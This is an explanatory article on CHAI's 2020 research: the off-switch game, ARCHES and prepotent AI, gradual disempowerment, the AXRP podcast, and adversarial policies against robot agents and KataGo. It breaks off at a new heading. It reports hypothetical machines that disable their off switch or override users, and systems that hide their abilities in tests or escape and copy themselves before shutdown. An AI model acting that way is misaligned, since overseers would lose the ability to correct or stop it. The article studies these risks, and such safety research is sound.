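# The Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2020: the ARCHES report, the AXRP podcast, and assistance compared with reward learning

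## CHAI's research program and the 2020 edition of the standard AI textbook

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. Its members study how people can keep control of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including future systems that make decisions as well as humans or better. The center dates from 2016, and its director is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor of computer science. In 2020, people at CHAI produced a new edition of the most widely used AI textbook, the ARCHES report on AI and human extinction, a paper comparing two ways of building helpful machines, and the first episodes of a podcast. Much of the center's research starts from Russell's proposal about what goal an AI system should have.

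In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) counted nine faculty investigators at CHAI, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers (some 25 of them PhD students) and a staff of five, with branches at Michigan and Cornell. Most of the center's money came from gifts by organizations and individuals. Its annual workshop drew 30 people in 2017 and 150 in 2020. CHAI aimed to turn AI research as a whole toward "provably beneficial" systems, which can be proved, from stated assumptions, to serve people and stay under their control. Its researchers therefore sent most of their papers to the big general conferences on machine learning and robotics, where the people they hoped to persuade would see them.

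### The standard model and Russell's alternative

Engineers usually give an AI system its goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or step. The system looks for the behavior that maximizes the total. Other branches of the field use a cost to minimize or a goal state to reach. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at CHAI, explains in a newsletter summary of Russell's views that researchers in all of these branches assume a definite, known objective. Russell calls this the standard model, in which people build a machine to pursue a fixed objective and assume they know that objective completely and correctly.

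The assumption is harmless in chess because the rules define winning. Russell's example of harm is social media, where the systems that choose news, posts and videos for half the world's population have fixed objectives such as maximizing "engagement", measured in practice by something countable like clicks. A system can get more clicks by finding items a person already likes, or by changing the person, since someone whose tastes have become more extreme is easier to predict. The reward function doesn't penalize changing people in this way. Russell blames these systems for a drift toward extremes that has eroded civility and arguably threatens political stability. He cites no measurements there, and the size of the effect is an empirical question. But the example works even if the effect is small, because the objective rewarded clicks and left out everything else the designers cared about.

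A wrong objective would matter less if people could always switch the machine off and try again. But a machine cannot reach its goal once it is off (in Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead"), so almost any fixed goal gives it a reason to stay on.

Russell's alternative has three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behavior. He set these out for general readers in *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) observed that he builds his case from Facebook, algorithmic bias and self-driving cars, and discusses the far future only when necessary for his argument.

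The mathematical version of the principles is the assistance game, in which a human and a machine share one payoff but only the human knows at the start what it is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues introduced it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The machine has a reason to help because it shares the payoff, and a reason to watch, ask and sometimes hold back because it doesn't know what the payoff is. CHAI describes this model as strictly more general than the standard one, which is the special case in which the machine has no uncertainty about the payoff.

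The progress report also identifies a gap in the proposal. "Version 0," as Russell and his staff call it, assumes that human preferences do not change. If they can change, a machine designed to satisfy them might do so by altering them, which is the same problem as with social media.

### The fourth edition of the textbook

Russell could spread the idea through the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, which he writes with Peter Norvig of Google. Pearson published the fourth edition on April 28, 2020. According to Russell, almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries use the book. He also cites a 2016 survey in *Nature* that ranked it the most widely adopted of roughly 80,000 computer science textbooks.

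Most of the changes in the 2020 edition are unrelated to safety. Deep learning had transformed the field since the third edition of 2009, and Russell and Norvig added chapters on deep learning, its use for language, probabilistic programming, and decisions involving several agents. They also added sections on privacy, fairness, the future of work, and safe AI.

A returning reader would notice the difference in the opening chapter. The third edition did mention existential risk and the Singularity (the idea that machine intelligence might escape human control by improving itself), but it mostly surveyed what various scholars had said. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* itself argues that the standard model "is probably not the right model in the long run". It asks the reader to specify the objective of a self-driving car. A strict goal of safety would keep the car in the garage,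 so the designer has to trade risk against progress, and then decide how much the car may annoy other drivers or shake up its passenger. A system with the wrong objective can be reset in a laboratory, but resetting it after it has acted in the world doesn't undo the damage, and a more capable system does more damage. Even chess becomes unsafe once a machine can act beyond the board, because a machine that cares only about winning has reason to blackmail its opponent or hijack extra computing power.

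Later chapters cover the technical material. In the US edition, Chapter 16 contains the argument that an uncertain machine will let people switch it off, Chapter 18 covers assistance games, and Chapter 22 covers inverse reinforcement learning, the methods for inferring people's preferences from their choices. Chapter 27 discusses two difficulties. The human mind is too complicated for preferences to be inferred easily from choices, and people may not have consistent preferences, individually or as a group.

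This material is a small share of the book. In the Global Edition, whose chapter numbers differ, Russell and Norvig give about four pages to the section on unknown preferences and about three to the one on inverse reinforcement learning, out of more than 1,100. Assistance games have no main section of their own. CHAI says in its progress report that the edition includes "most of the technical material" from a long list of the center's papers, which seems overstated given the table of contents. Russell and Norvig are more candid in the book itself. They call it unfortunate that nearly all AI research, and therefore nearly all the book's technical content, falls within the standard model, and they describe what they have from the new framework as early results.

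It is unclear how many students read these pages, because the adoption figures count universities, and a lecturer can use the book for a whole term without reaching the end of Chapter 16. At least one course has taught the central example from the research literature. Eric Nalisnick's University of Amsterdam lecture *The Off-Switch Problem* presents it alongside other work on machines that accept correction. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of a talk by Norvig, he said the hard part of AI is deciding what to optimize, not the algorithms, which fits the emphasis of the new first chapter.

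### The off-switch game

The example in Chapter 16 comes from a 2017 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell. Earlier researchers had started with a machine that already had a goal and tried to add a willingness to shut down. At best, this produced a machine that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the machine unsure of the goal.

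Robbie, a robot assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Harriet, who is busy. Robbie does not know how much she would like it. Counting "no booking" as 0, the hotel's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere from −40 to +60. Robbie has three options:

- Book at once. The average of the range is 10.
- Switch itself off. That is worth 0.
- Propose the booking and let Harriet decide. She approves if the value is positive, which has probability 0.6, and in those cases the value averages 30. Otherwise she switches Robbie off, for 0. The total is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

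In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through the same figures, which come from *Human Compatible*. Robbie gains 8 points by asking because Harriet prevents bad bookings, which have a 40% chance of occurring and an average loss of 20. In general, the value of deferring is the value of acting with every negative outcome replaced by zero. This can never be lower than the value of acting, so a robot that wants what Harriet wants never does worse by letting her control the off switch, as long as she uses it correctly.

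The model also assigns no penalty to asking. If interrupting Harriet lowered her payoff by more than 8 points, Robbie should book without asking. Uncertainty gives Robbie a reason to ask only if it includes the possibility that booking is bad. If the hotel were worth somewhere between +10 and +60, booking and asking would both average 35, so Robbie would have no reason to prefer asking. The textbook's first chapter overstates the result as a rule that a machine has a positive incentive to permit shutdown if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. The result covers one particular incentive in one small game, and a designer could give a machine that is certain of the objective an incentive to permit shutdown by rewarding shutdown directly.

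### The paperclip game

Harriet can only say yes or no in the off-switch game, but the paperclip game shows how she can convey what she wants through ordinary work. A paperclip is worth t to her and a staple 1 − t, where t lies between 0 and 1 and only she knows it. She goes first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. Robbie sees what she made, and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Suppose he makes the same mix she did.

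| Harriet makes | Robbie makes | Total value to Harriet |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − t) |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51t + 51(1 − t) = 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92t |

Making two staples beats making one of each when 92(1 − t) is more than 51, which means t is below 1 − 51/92, or 0.446. Making two paperclips is best when 92t is more than 51, which means t is above 0.554. In between, Harriet should make one of each.

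Robbie's replies are also the best he can make. Suppose he starts by treating every value of t as equally likely. If Harriet makes two staples, t must be between 0 and 0.446, with an average of 0.223. Making 90 staples is then worth about 70, compared with 50 for fifty of each and 20 for 90 paperclips. If she makes one of each, t averages 0.5, so fifty of each (worth 50) is better than 90 of either item (worth 45). Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

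The game is interesting because of its middle option, making one paperclip and one staple. Someone working without a robot would never do better by choosing it. At t = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth only 1.00. Harriet makes one of each anyway, giving up 0.02 on her own items but gaining 4.1 on Robbie's, because Robbie learns from her choice that she values the two nearly equally. This depends on both of them using the same code. If they both used two paperclips to mean "make staples", they would also be in equilibrium, at slightly lower value, but if Harriet used one code and Robbie the other, she would get a great many of the wrong item.

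### When the machine is certain and wrong

Now suppose Robbie is sure the hotel is worth +10 to Harriet, when in fact she would hate it. Robbie would then regard any refusal as a mistake. Robbie sees nothing to gain by asking, and something to lose if there is any chance that she answers wrongly, so it books the room. If Harriet reaches for the switch, Robbie calculates that disabling it would be better for her.

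CHAI concedes the main objection to the off-switch result. Russell and his staff write that the result does not fully resolve "incorrigibility", the field's word for a machine's resistance to shutdown and repair. A machine whose prior (the probabilities it starts with) is badly specified can wrongly come to believe that it knows human preferences perfectly, and it can then still resist. They claim only to have "taken a bite out of" the problem and made it easier to discuss which assumptions hold.

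Shah summarizes two critics who thought a machine's uncertainty gives little assurance that it will let itself be switched off. Ryan Carey argued that a shutdown button is a last resort, so it should not depend on the machine's beliefs being right. Eliezer Yudkowsky worried that an uncertain machine would gather evidence until it had nothing more to learn, then maximize its best estimate just as a standard-model machine would, with the same reasons to disable the switch.

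Shah answers that both arguments have force only if the machine is wrong about human preferences. A machine that has correctly learned all there is to learn knows that people do not want to die, and it can serve them well without deferring to them. That seems right, but it does not answer Carey, because the button exists for cases where the machine is wrong about those preferences.

In *Human Compatible* Russell tries to make the other case rarer. He proposes that designers never let the machine give any hypothesis about human preferences a probability of zero, and that the machine start with simple hypotheses and widen the set when they explain the evidence badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle. In practice it may take too much computation, and it is not obvious how it would handle preferences that change. The error might also lie in the machine's assumption about how behavior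 reflects preferences, which a wider prior over preferences would not fix. CHAI's plans from September 2020 list as open questions whether a universal prior could avoid these failures, and whether the weak prior needed for safety would make the machine less useful.

Neth shows that a robot may not defer even if it keeps every probability above zero. Suppose Robbie is more confident, with the hotel's value spread evenly from −10 to +90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Now suppose Harriet's answer is misleading with some small probability e, because Robbie mishears her or she is fooling herself. The value of asking drops to 40.5 − 41e, which is below 40 once e passes about 1.2%. For the original hotel, the value of asking is 18 − 26e, and asking stays ahead until about 31% of her answers are wrong. So the more confident the robot is, the lower the error rate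 at which it stops deferring, whether or not its confidence is justified.

One could reply that a robot should override an answer it has good grounds to distrust. *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, a 2017 paper by CHAI researchers, made a similar point, finding that the best performance came from neither perfect obedience nor perfect stubbornness. The progress report draws an uncomfortable lesson from this, that economic pressure for efficiency will tend to produce systems that sometimes ignore their users. Neth grants that overriding can be rational when the robot's prior is reasonable. But Russell turned to uncertainty because nobody can write down the right reward function, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down. A needless hotel booking is a minor mistake, but Neth's other example, which Russell also uses, is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky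 orange.

Part of the problem may be how the robot interprets people's actions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a CHAI alumnus now at Princeton, have a person and a robot take turns stacking blocks. The robot considers two possible target shapes, an L and one other. At one point, a block on top and a block at the side are equally good next steps toward the L, but only the side block leads to the other shape. The person wants the other shape and places the side block.

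A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone treats this move as certain if the person wanted the other shape, and as having a probability of one half if the person wanted the L. If the robot's prior probability for the other shape was b, its updated probability is 2b/(1 + b). A prior of 0.3 rises to 0.46, which is still under a half, so the robot completes the L. Whenever b is below one third, no move available to the person prevents this. The person cannot correct the robot in time, even though the person made no mistake and the robot never ruled out the true goal.

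Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose having the robot treat the move as a deliberate signal, like Harriet's mixed pair. Someone who wanted the L would have put the block on top, where it could not be misread, so a side block must mean the other shape. They prove that in a certain class of assistance games, a robot reasoning this way can identify the goal in one step, whatever it initially believed. They tested the approach on a simple block-building task, and the robot still needs to have the right shape on its list.

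## The ARCHES report of May 2020

Andrew Critch, then a research scientist at CHAI, and David Krueger, then at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, known as ARCHES. CHAI announced the report on May 30, 2020. The examples of Harriet and Robbie and of the pair who stack blocks each involve one person and one robot. ARCHES also covers what could go wrong when many people hand tasks to many AI systems, up to and including human extinction.

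Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed extinction from AI at length. They reviewed five earlier agendas, including one by Russell and colleagues, and found no direct discussion of extinction in any of them. They wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in the subject and wanted to know what technical work it might call for. They did not try to show that extinction is likely or that preventing it should override other ethical concerns, and they wrote that the AI systems of 2020 posed no existential risk. They did not rank the 29 research directions that fill most of the report.

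ARCHES defines "existential safety" as preventing human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known term "existential risk" also covers permanent stagnation and other ruined futures. Critch and Krueger limited their term to extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad. CHAI's goal of "provably beneficial" AI is harder to define, because it requires first settling what benefits humanity.

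### Prepotent AI

The report's main new concept is prepotence. An AI technology is prepotent if its deployment would meet two conditions:

- It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all agreed to try. Changing its character without stopping it does not count.

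The funder Open Philanthropy's term "transformative AI" roughly matches the first condition alone. Superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, is an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger think a technology could become unstoppable with much less. A virus can kill a large animal without being smarter than the animal in any sense, because it only has to get past the immune system. They name three capabilities that might each be enough:

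- Technological autonomy: outdoing the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers in independent research.
- Replication speed: making copies and using up physical resources too fast for civilization to intervene.
- Social acumen: manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually.

ARCHES uses the Holocaust, which Hitler's words did much to bring about, as its example of social acumen. The example shows how much harm persuasion can do, but it falls short of prepotence because other countries stopped the Nazi regime.

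CHAI's announcement described prepotence as an "arguably inevitable" existential threat that is weaker than superintelligence and likely to arrive sooner. The phrase "arguably inevitable" goes further than the report, which takes no position on how likely any of this is.

ARCHES defines misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI, as prepotent AI that humanity could not survive. The definition depends only on survival, so a prepotent system that kept people alive in misery would not count as MPAI. A system can also become prepotent, or unsurvivable, long after its release. Critch and Krueger count that moment as a deployment too, because people lose control either way.

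### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger argue that prepotent AI would be deadly by default, in four steps:

1. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and narrow ranges of temperature, pressure and radiation. Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars.
2. Prepotent AI, by definition, changes the whole Earth in a way nobody can stop.
3. Any particular route from such changes to a deadly Earth is unlikely, but there are many routes, and changes add up over time.
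4. So a prepotent AI that nobody has tried to make safe would probably make the Earth unsurvivable. Coordinated safety work would lower the risk, by an amount nobody yet knows how to calculate.

If there were ten conditions vital to human survival, each with an independent 10% chance of being lost, people would have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of keeping all ten and about a 65% chance of dying out. But the chances are independent only if nothing in the system's design links them. A system that successfully pursued the goal of keeping people alive would protect the air, water and food together.

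The fact that most possible states of the Earth are unsurvivable doesn't show that a designed system would probably be unsurvivable. Most arrangements of a thousand tons of steel would not carry traffic, but bridges do, because engineers don't choose arrangements at random. Critch and Krueger partly allow for this by limiting their conclusion to a system deployed "absent any effort to render it safe", which they compare to an arbitrarily generated planet. They add that the actual danger depends on the distribution the technology comes from, and therefore on how hard people work on safety.

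Rohin Shah made the same point in the Alignment Newsletter. People make big changes to the environment but could easily preserve deer habitats if they wanted to, and a generally intelligent AI could just as easily keep humans alive. If developers build systems that try to do what humanity wants, Shah thought, "we're probably fine". But if many systems serve users who are in conflict with each other, their combined effect is closer to random, and extinction becomes more likely.

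Critch and Krueger leave open how much safety work would be enough, and cite evidence on both sides. According to Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", people should expect catastrophic failures in complex systems with tightly coupled parts. But research on highly reliable organizations suggests that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without an incident. Even a record like that offers little reassurance about a technology that nobody could turn off. Critch and Krueger ask why anyone would take the risk when people could build highly beneficial AI that is not prepotent.

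### From one user to many

Critch and Krueger describe the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand tasks to AI systems. They prefer this word to "alignment" because it is unclear what it would mean to align a system with several people who disagree. They label each case by the number of humans and then the number of AI systems. For example, single/single delegation is one person using one system, and multi/single is many people sharing one. An institution can count as a single human if it is united enough.

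Most earlier research on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with single/single delegation, in which one person delegates to one AI system. According to the "multiplicity thesis", this situation would not last long once people could delegate effectively to a powerful system. Outsiders would want a share of control, and the creators might disagree about how to use the system, so more people would become involved. The creators could also sell copies, and rival labs would try to build their own, so the number of systems would grow.

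The thesis is a claim about incentives, and the outcome they favor could be prevented. For example, a government could seize the system, or the first owner could use it to stop anyone else from building one. In a later post, Critch said he expected powerful aligned AI to spread widely but might be wrong.

Even if the thesis is right, people might handle the result well. Optimists can point to the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries signed it in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Internet engineers have also agreed on shared protocols without a formal hierarchy. Pessimists can point to the stock market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, which came from competing firms' trading algorithms, and to the First World War, when military thinking lagged behind the machine gun and mustard gas. Critch and Krueger imagine that ten years from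 now half of all people can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance quickly, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase.

ARCHES does not choose between the two views and concludes only that it is wise to work on multi/multi problems before society urgently needs the answers. This conclusion holds as long as the pessimists have a reasonable chance of being right.

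Repeated use of AI also raises the safety standard that each use must meet. Critch considers an operation that AI systems perform a million times, where one failure could be catastrophic. To be even 55% sure that every run is safe, one has to be 99.99994% sure of each run on average.

Critch took a firmer position in a September 2020 podcast interview. According to the Future of Life Institute (2020), which produced it, he thought existential risk was most likely to come from externalities, harms that fall on people outside a transaction, arising among many competing AI systems and their owners. Air pollution is a familiar example, since each driver gains from driving and everyone shares the harm. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blog post that quotes the interview at length, includes his claim that solving single/single alignment would "shorten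 the timeline". A company can't sell a powerful system until it does what buyers want. Once it does, the technology leaves the laboratory, and there is no time left to prepare for the multi/multi case.

This assumes that buyers would turn down a misaligned system. They might not notice the misalignment if the system did most of what they asked and failed only in rare or hidden ways. Companies could then release powerful AI with the single/single problem still partly unsolved.

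### Five kinds of deployment and four social conditions

Critch and Krueger sort every possible MPAI deployment by asking a series of questions and stopping at the first "yes".

| Type | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, uncoordinated development | Was no single team mainly responsible? | One group's system gains a missing ability from another group's open-source algorithm |
| 1b, unrecognized prepotence | Did the team fail to see that the system was or would become prepotent? | The system's behavior in tests hides the extent of its abilities |
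| 1c, unrecognized misalignment | Did the team fail to see that humanity could not survive it? | Developers knowingly build a prepotent system for a good purpose and overestimate its alignment |
| 1d, involuntary deployment | Did it happen without the team's permission? | Hackers steal the code, or the system finds its own way out |
| 1e, voluntary deployment | (All remaining cases) | A military or terrorist group hopes to control the system and threaten its enemies |

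The scheme covers every case because 1e includes whatever the other types leave out. It helps identify who would have to act differently, but not which type is most likely. Some cases involve no change to the AI. For example, a war could weaken humanity until a system it could previously have survived becomes deadly, which falls under 1d.

A second tier lists social conditions that make these deployments more likely. Critch and Krueger do not claim that this tier is complete. In a development race (2a), competing teams cut back on safety to get ahead. In human enfeeblement (2c), people lose physical or mental abilities because machines do so much for them, and then mismanage the dangerous technologies they have inherited. Impaired discussion (2d) could come from false alarms, party politics, secrecy, or the subject's association with science fiction. The report offers no technical research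 direction for 2d.

Economic displacement (2b) begins with AI systems replacing workers. Autonomous corporations then outcompete human institutions, perhaps first in finance and manufacturing, and later in mining, oil and forestry. If these companies can sustain and expand an economy without people, people have nothing left to trade and no influence over the companies. The machine economy as a whole would be prepotent, though nobody decided to build it. Its waste or use of resources could then make the Earth unlivable, which would be a type 1a deployment. The fragility argument is strongest here because no designer is responsible for keeping the whole system safe.

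### The 29 research directions

Critch and Krueger divide each kind of delegation by three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying what the system should do. Control is keeping or regaining command of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for instance by shutting the system down. The 29 directions fall into the resulting grid as follows.

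| Delegation | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The case that most concerned Critch has the fewest research directions, and ARCHES describes problems there without proposals for addressing them. For example, shutting down a whole network of AI systems can be dangerous even if each one has a safe way to shut down, just as a hospital can spare one sick doctor but not all of them.

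Research on the simpler cases should help with the harder ones, and comprehension should help with instruction and control. Deployment can have the opposite effect, because after a breakthrough in single/single delegation, many systems may be in use before anyone understands how they will interact. For this reason Critch and Krueger discuss the possible harms of each research direction as well as its benefits. They were following a group of computer scientists who proposed in 2018 that peer reviewers require such discussion in every paper.

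Direction 9 concerns shutdown and handoff. The off-switch game models whether a robot will let a person press its off switch, while Direction 9 covers what happens afterwards. A self-driving car that stops steering is more dangerous than one that keeps going, so a safe shutdown usually means passing control to a person or another machine. Good general methods would help people recover when a system turned out to be more powerful or less aligned than its developers had thought. Training people for handoffs might also keep some of them employed and alert.

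The closest existing work was Electric Elves, which researchers at the University of Southern California used for six months to schedule meetings, order meals and find speakers. To decide when to pass a choice to a person, the system weighed who would probably decide better, how likely the person was to answer in time, and how much harm a delay would do. Critch and Krueger suggest looking for similar principles elsewhere, with a second AI standing in for the human in early tests. Success in one setting could create false confidence, since a method that works for one car and one driver may fail in air traffic control, where the people taking over have to coordinate with one another. A powerful system might also copy itself before it shuts down.

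Direction 29 is to find "human-compatible equilibria", roles in which nobody has much reason to replace a person with a machine. In the report's example, Alice writes a blog to attract clients to her small business. Her competitors hire firms that specialize in search rankings, so she hires one too, first for the layout, then for the headlines, and finally for entire posts. People can similarly lose their roles to machines because the machines are faster, make better decisions, or can show a business partner their internal workings, which a person can't.

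The mathematical starting point is a game in which each player submits a computer program to play for her. The two programs are in "program equilibrium" if neither player would want to replace hers after seeing the other's. Critch and Krueger propose writing a program P that imitates a human H, and pairing it with an AI system Q. The three form a human-compatible equilibrium if P and Q are in program equilibrium and P's play against Q predicts H's very well. Critch had already proved that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. His proof avoids an endless loop in which each program simulates the other. As a next step, Critch and Krueger suggested using models of people from cognitive science as P.

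This definition rules out any incentive to replace P with a different program, but not the incentive to replace H with P. The better P imitates the person, the better it could do the person's job. Critch and Krueger name a different side effect, which is that the same research might help AI systems form stable networks in which they work well with each other but badly with people.

### Reception and Critch's ranking

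In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah wrote that he loved the directness of the report's opening and liked both the single/multi analysis and the separation of extinction from "provably beneficial" AI. He was happy with the list of research directions overall, though some did not seem particularly useful to him. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* is a blog post whose writer had assumed, without examining the idea, that solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe, and was surprised to find Critch's case against it plausible.

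In the later post, Critch gave the priorities that the report had left out. He gave ten existing research areas scores out of ten, which he called "entirely subjective". He also widened the definition of existential safety to include risks as morally serious as extinction. "Zero" in the table means that the simplest setting for the research has no human in it.

| Research area | Setting | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
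|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimization | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 4 |
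| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Robustness to new conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Critch gave preference learning one point out of ten, although it is central to Russell's program and one of the main subjects at Critch's own center. He agreed that it helps with alignment, but he expected companies to use it mostly to model consumers. He also thought progress in alignment would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties.

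Critch believed that technical research does the most good when it makes future regulation feasible. A company can easily dismiss a demand for fair or understandable AI if nobody knows how to meet it, but dismissing it is harder once researchers have published a method. He valued interpretability, the study of how to make an AI system's reasoning understandable to people, partly because institutions can cooperate more easily when they can see how each other's AI systems work.

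Critch's argument against preference learning also applies, at least partly, to interpretability. He predicted that companies would use interpretability to develop products faster, and said that he might then become less enthusiastic about it. The difference between a score of 1 and a score of 8 therefore depends on a guess about which uses will dominate.

### From economic displacement to gradual disempowerment

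Krueger returned to economic displacement in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025), which argues that economies, states and cultures serve people because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labor has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, workers lose their wages, their influence as consumers and their power to strike. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens.

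This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind those that do not. People also stop training for jobs they expect to lose, which makes replacing them more attractive.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may still live well on investments or a basic income, but they no longer influence how the economy develops. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot meet their basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. This is a more specific route to extinction than the one in ARCHES, which appealed to human fragility in general terms.

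*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the scenario into a flowchart, from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs, and people who cannot afford to survive. It recommends managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. Those measures could prevent absolute disempowerment, but people with a generous basic income could still have no say in anything.

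Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as the driving force and society as passive. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process, such as protest and political conflict. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an abrupt social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

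The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that companies made rich by AI would use their money to shape policy and public opinion. But they explain only how resistance might fail, and resistance to an industry's product succeeded with the Montreal Protocol. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly. Those reasons don't by themselves make a good outcome more likely, because the upheaval Jedlička predicts could also leave countries less able to agree on limits.

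## Remote work in 2020 and the launch of the AXRP podcast

By the time CHAI announced ARCHES in May 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic had sent most of the center's members home. They lost the use of a new 14,000-square-foot space in Berkeley Way West, which CHAI had deliberately chosen to share with the rest of Berkeley's AI research lab. According to Russell, CHAI's graduate students thought informal activities, such as mentoring one another and talking with the lab's faculty, did more for their training than seminars and courses. Chance conversations are harder to replace by video than seminars are.

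The University of California, San Diego postponed a day-long symposium on *Human Compatible* planned for March 2020. In April, CHAI met virtually with the Tianxia Fellowship as part of its effort to build ties with China. CHAI also moved its annual workshop online.

Attendance at the workshop rose from 30 in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020. Going online may have made it easier to attend, but the growth in 2020 (67%) was about the same as in the two years before (67% and 80%). A little over half of the 2020 participants said they had made significant changes to their work as a result of the workshop. These figures come from CHAI itself, which chose participants largely on the recommendation of earlier ones, so many were probably open to persuasion. Russell doesn't report the share who changed their work in earlier years, so there is no way to tell whether meeting online helped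 or hurt.

In September 2020 CHAI planned an online seminar series that would include all the active research centers, worldwide or at least across North America. CHAI said the series would "help tie together this growing field", and it also intended to expand the in-person workshop. In one sentence of the same plans, CHAI mentioned that some students wanted to develop a podcast, but it gave no reason and didn't connect the podcast to the pandemic.

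### A podcast about research papers

Daniel Filan, a doctoral student at CHAI, launched the AI X-risk Research Podcast in December 2020 (CHAI, *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast*, 2021). "X-risk" is short for existential risk, and AXRP is pronounced "axe-urp". In each episode, Filan interviews a researcher, usually about a paper, and publishes a full transcript. On the podcast's website, he says he hopes to bring out why the work was done and how it might reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, a term he does not limit to extinction.

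AXRP's first three guests were Adam Gleave, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch, all from CHAI. Gleave discussed AI systems that fail against opponents who behave strangely, Shah discussed systems that misinterpret people's mistakes, and Critch discussed systems with two owners who disagree.

### Adversarial policies

Gleave's paper, *Adversarial Policies* (2020), is about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which behavior earns reward. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. Researchers already knew they could fool an image classifier by changing a few pixels, but someone playing against a robot usually can't edit the robot's sensor data. Gleave, Russell and four colleagues asked whether an opponent could cause the same kind of failure just by moving in certain ways.

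Gleave's team used simulated two-player games, most of them between humanoid robots. Other researchers had trained the "victims" against copies of themselves, which should have prepared them for many kinds of opponent. The team froze each victim's policy and trained an adversary against it, rewarding the adversary for winning. The adversary had no access to the victim's internal workings and trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the victim had.

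In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground moving its limbs in ways that looked random, and the runner fell over.

To find out why, the team hid the blocker's position from the runner and gave it a fixed value instead. The runner then did much better against the adversary, although it did worse against ordinary blockers. So the adversary was winning mainly by affecting what the runner saw, and hardly at all by physically blocking it. Retraining the runner against one adversary protected it from that adversary, but the team could then train a new adversary that beat it.

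The attacks worked best on robots with many joints, and therefore many numbers to observe, and less well on simpler four-legged robots. Russell took the result as a clear demonstration of a view already common at CHAI, that a system can seem reliable under other tests and still have serious failure modes.

Gleave, listed in CHAI's *Our People* as the founder of the research organization FAR AI, later helped show that adversarial policies can also beat a system that is very good at its game, which these robots arguably were not. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), he and his colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human Go player, in more than 97% of games. The adversary played Go badly by normal standards, and human experts could learn and use its trick.

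### Learning human biases

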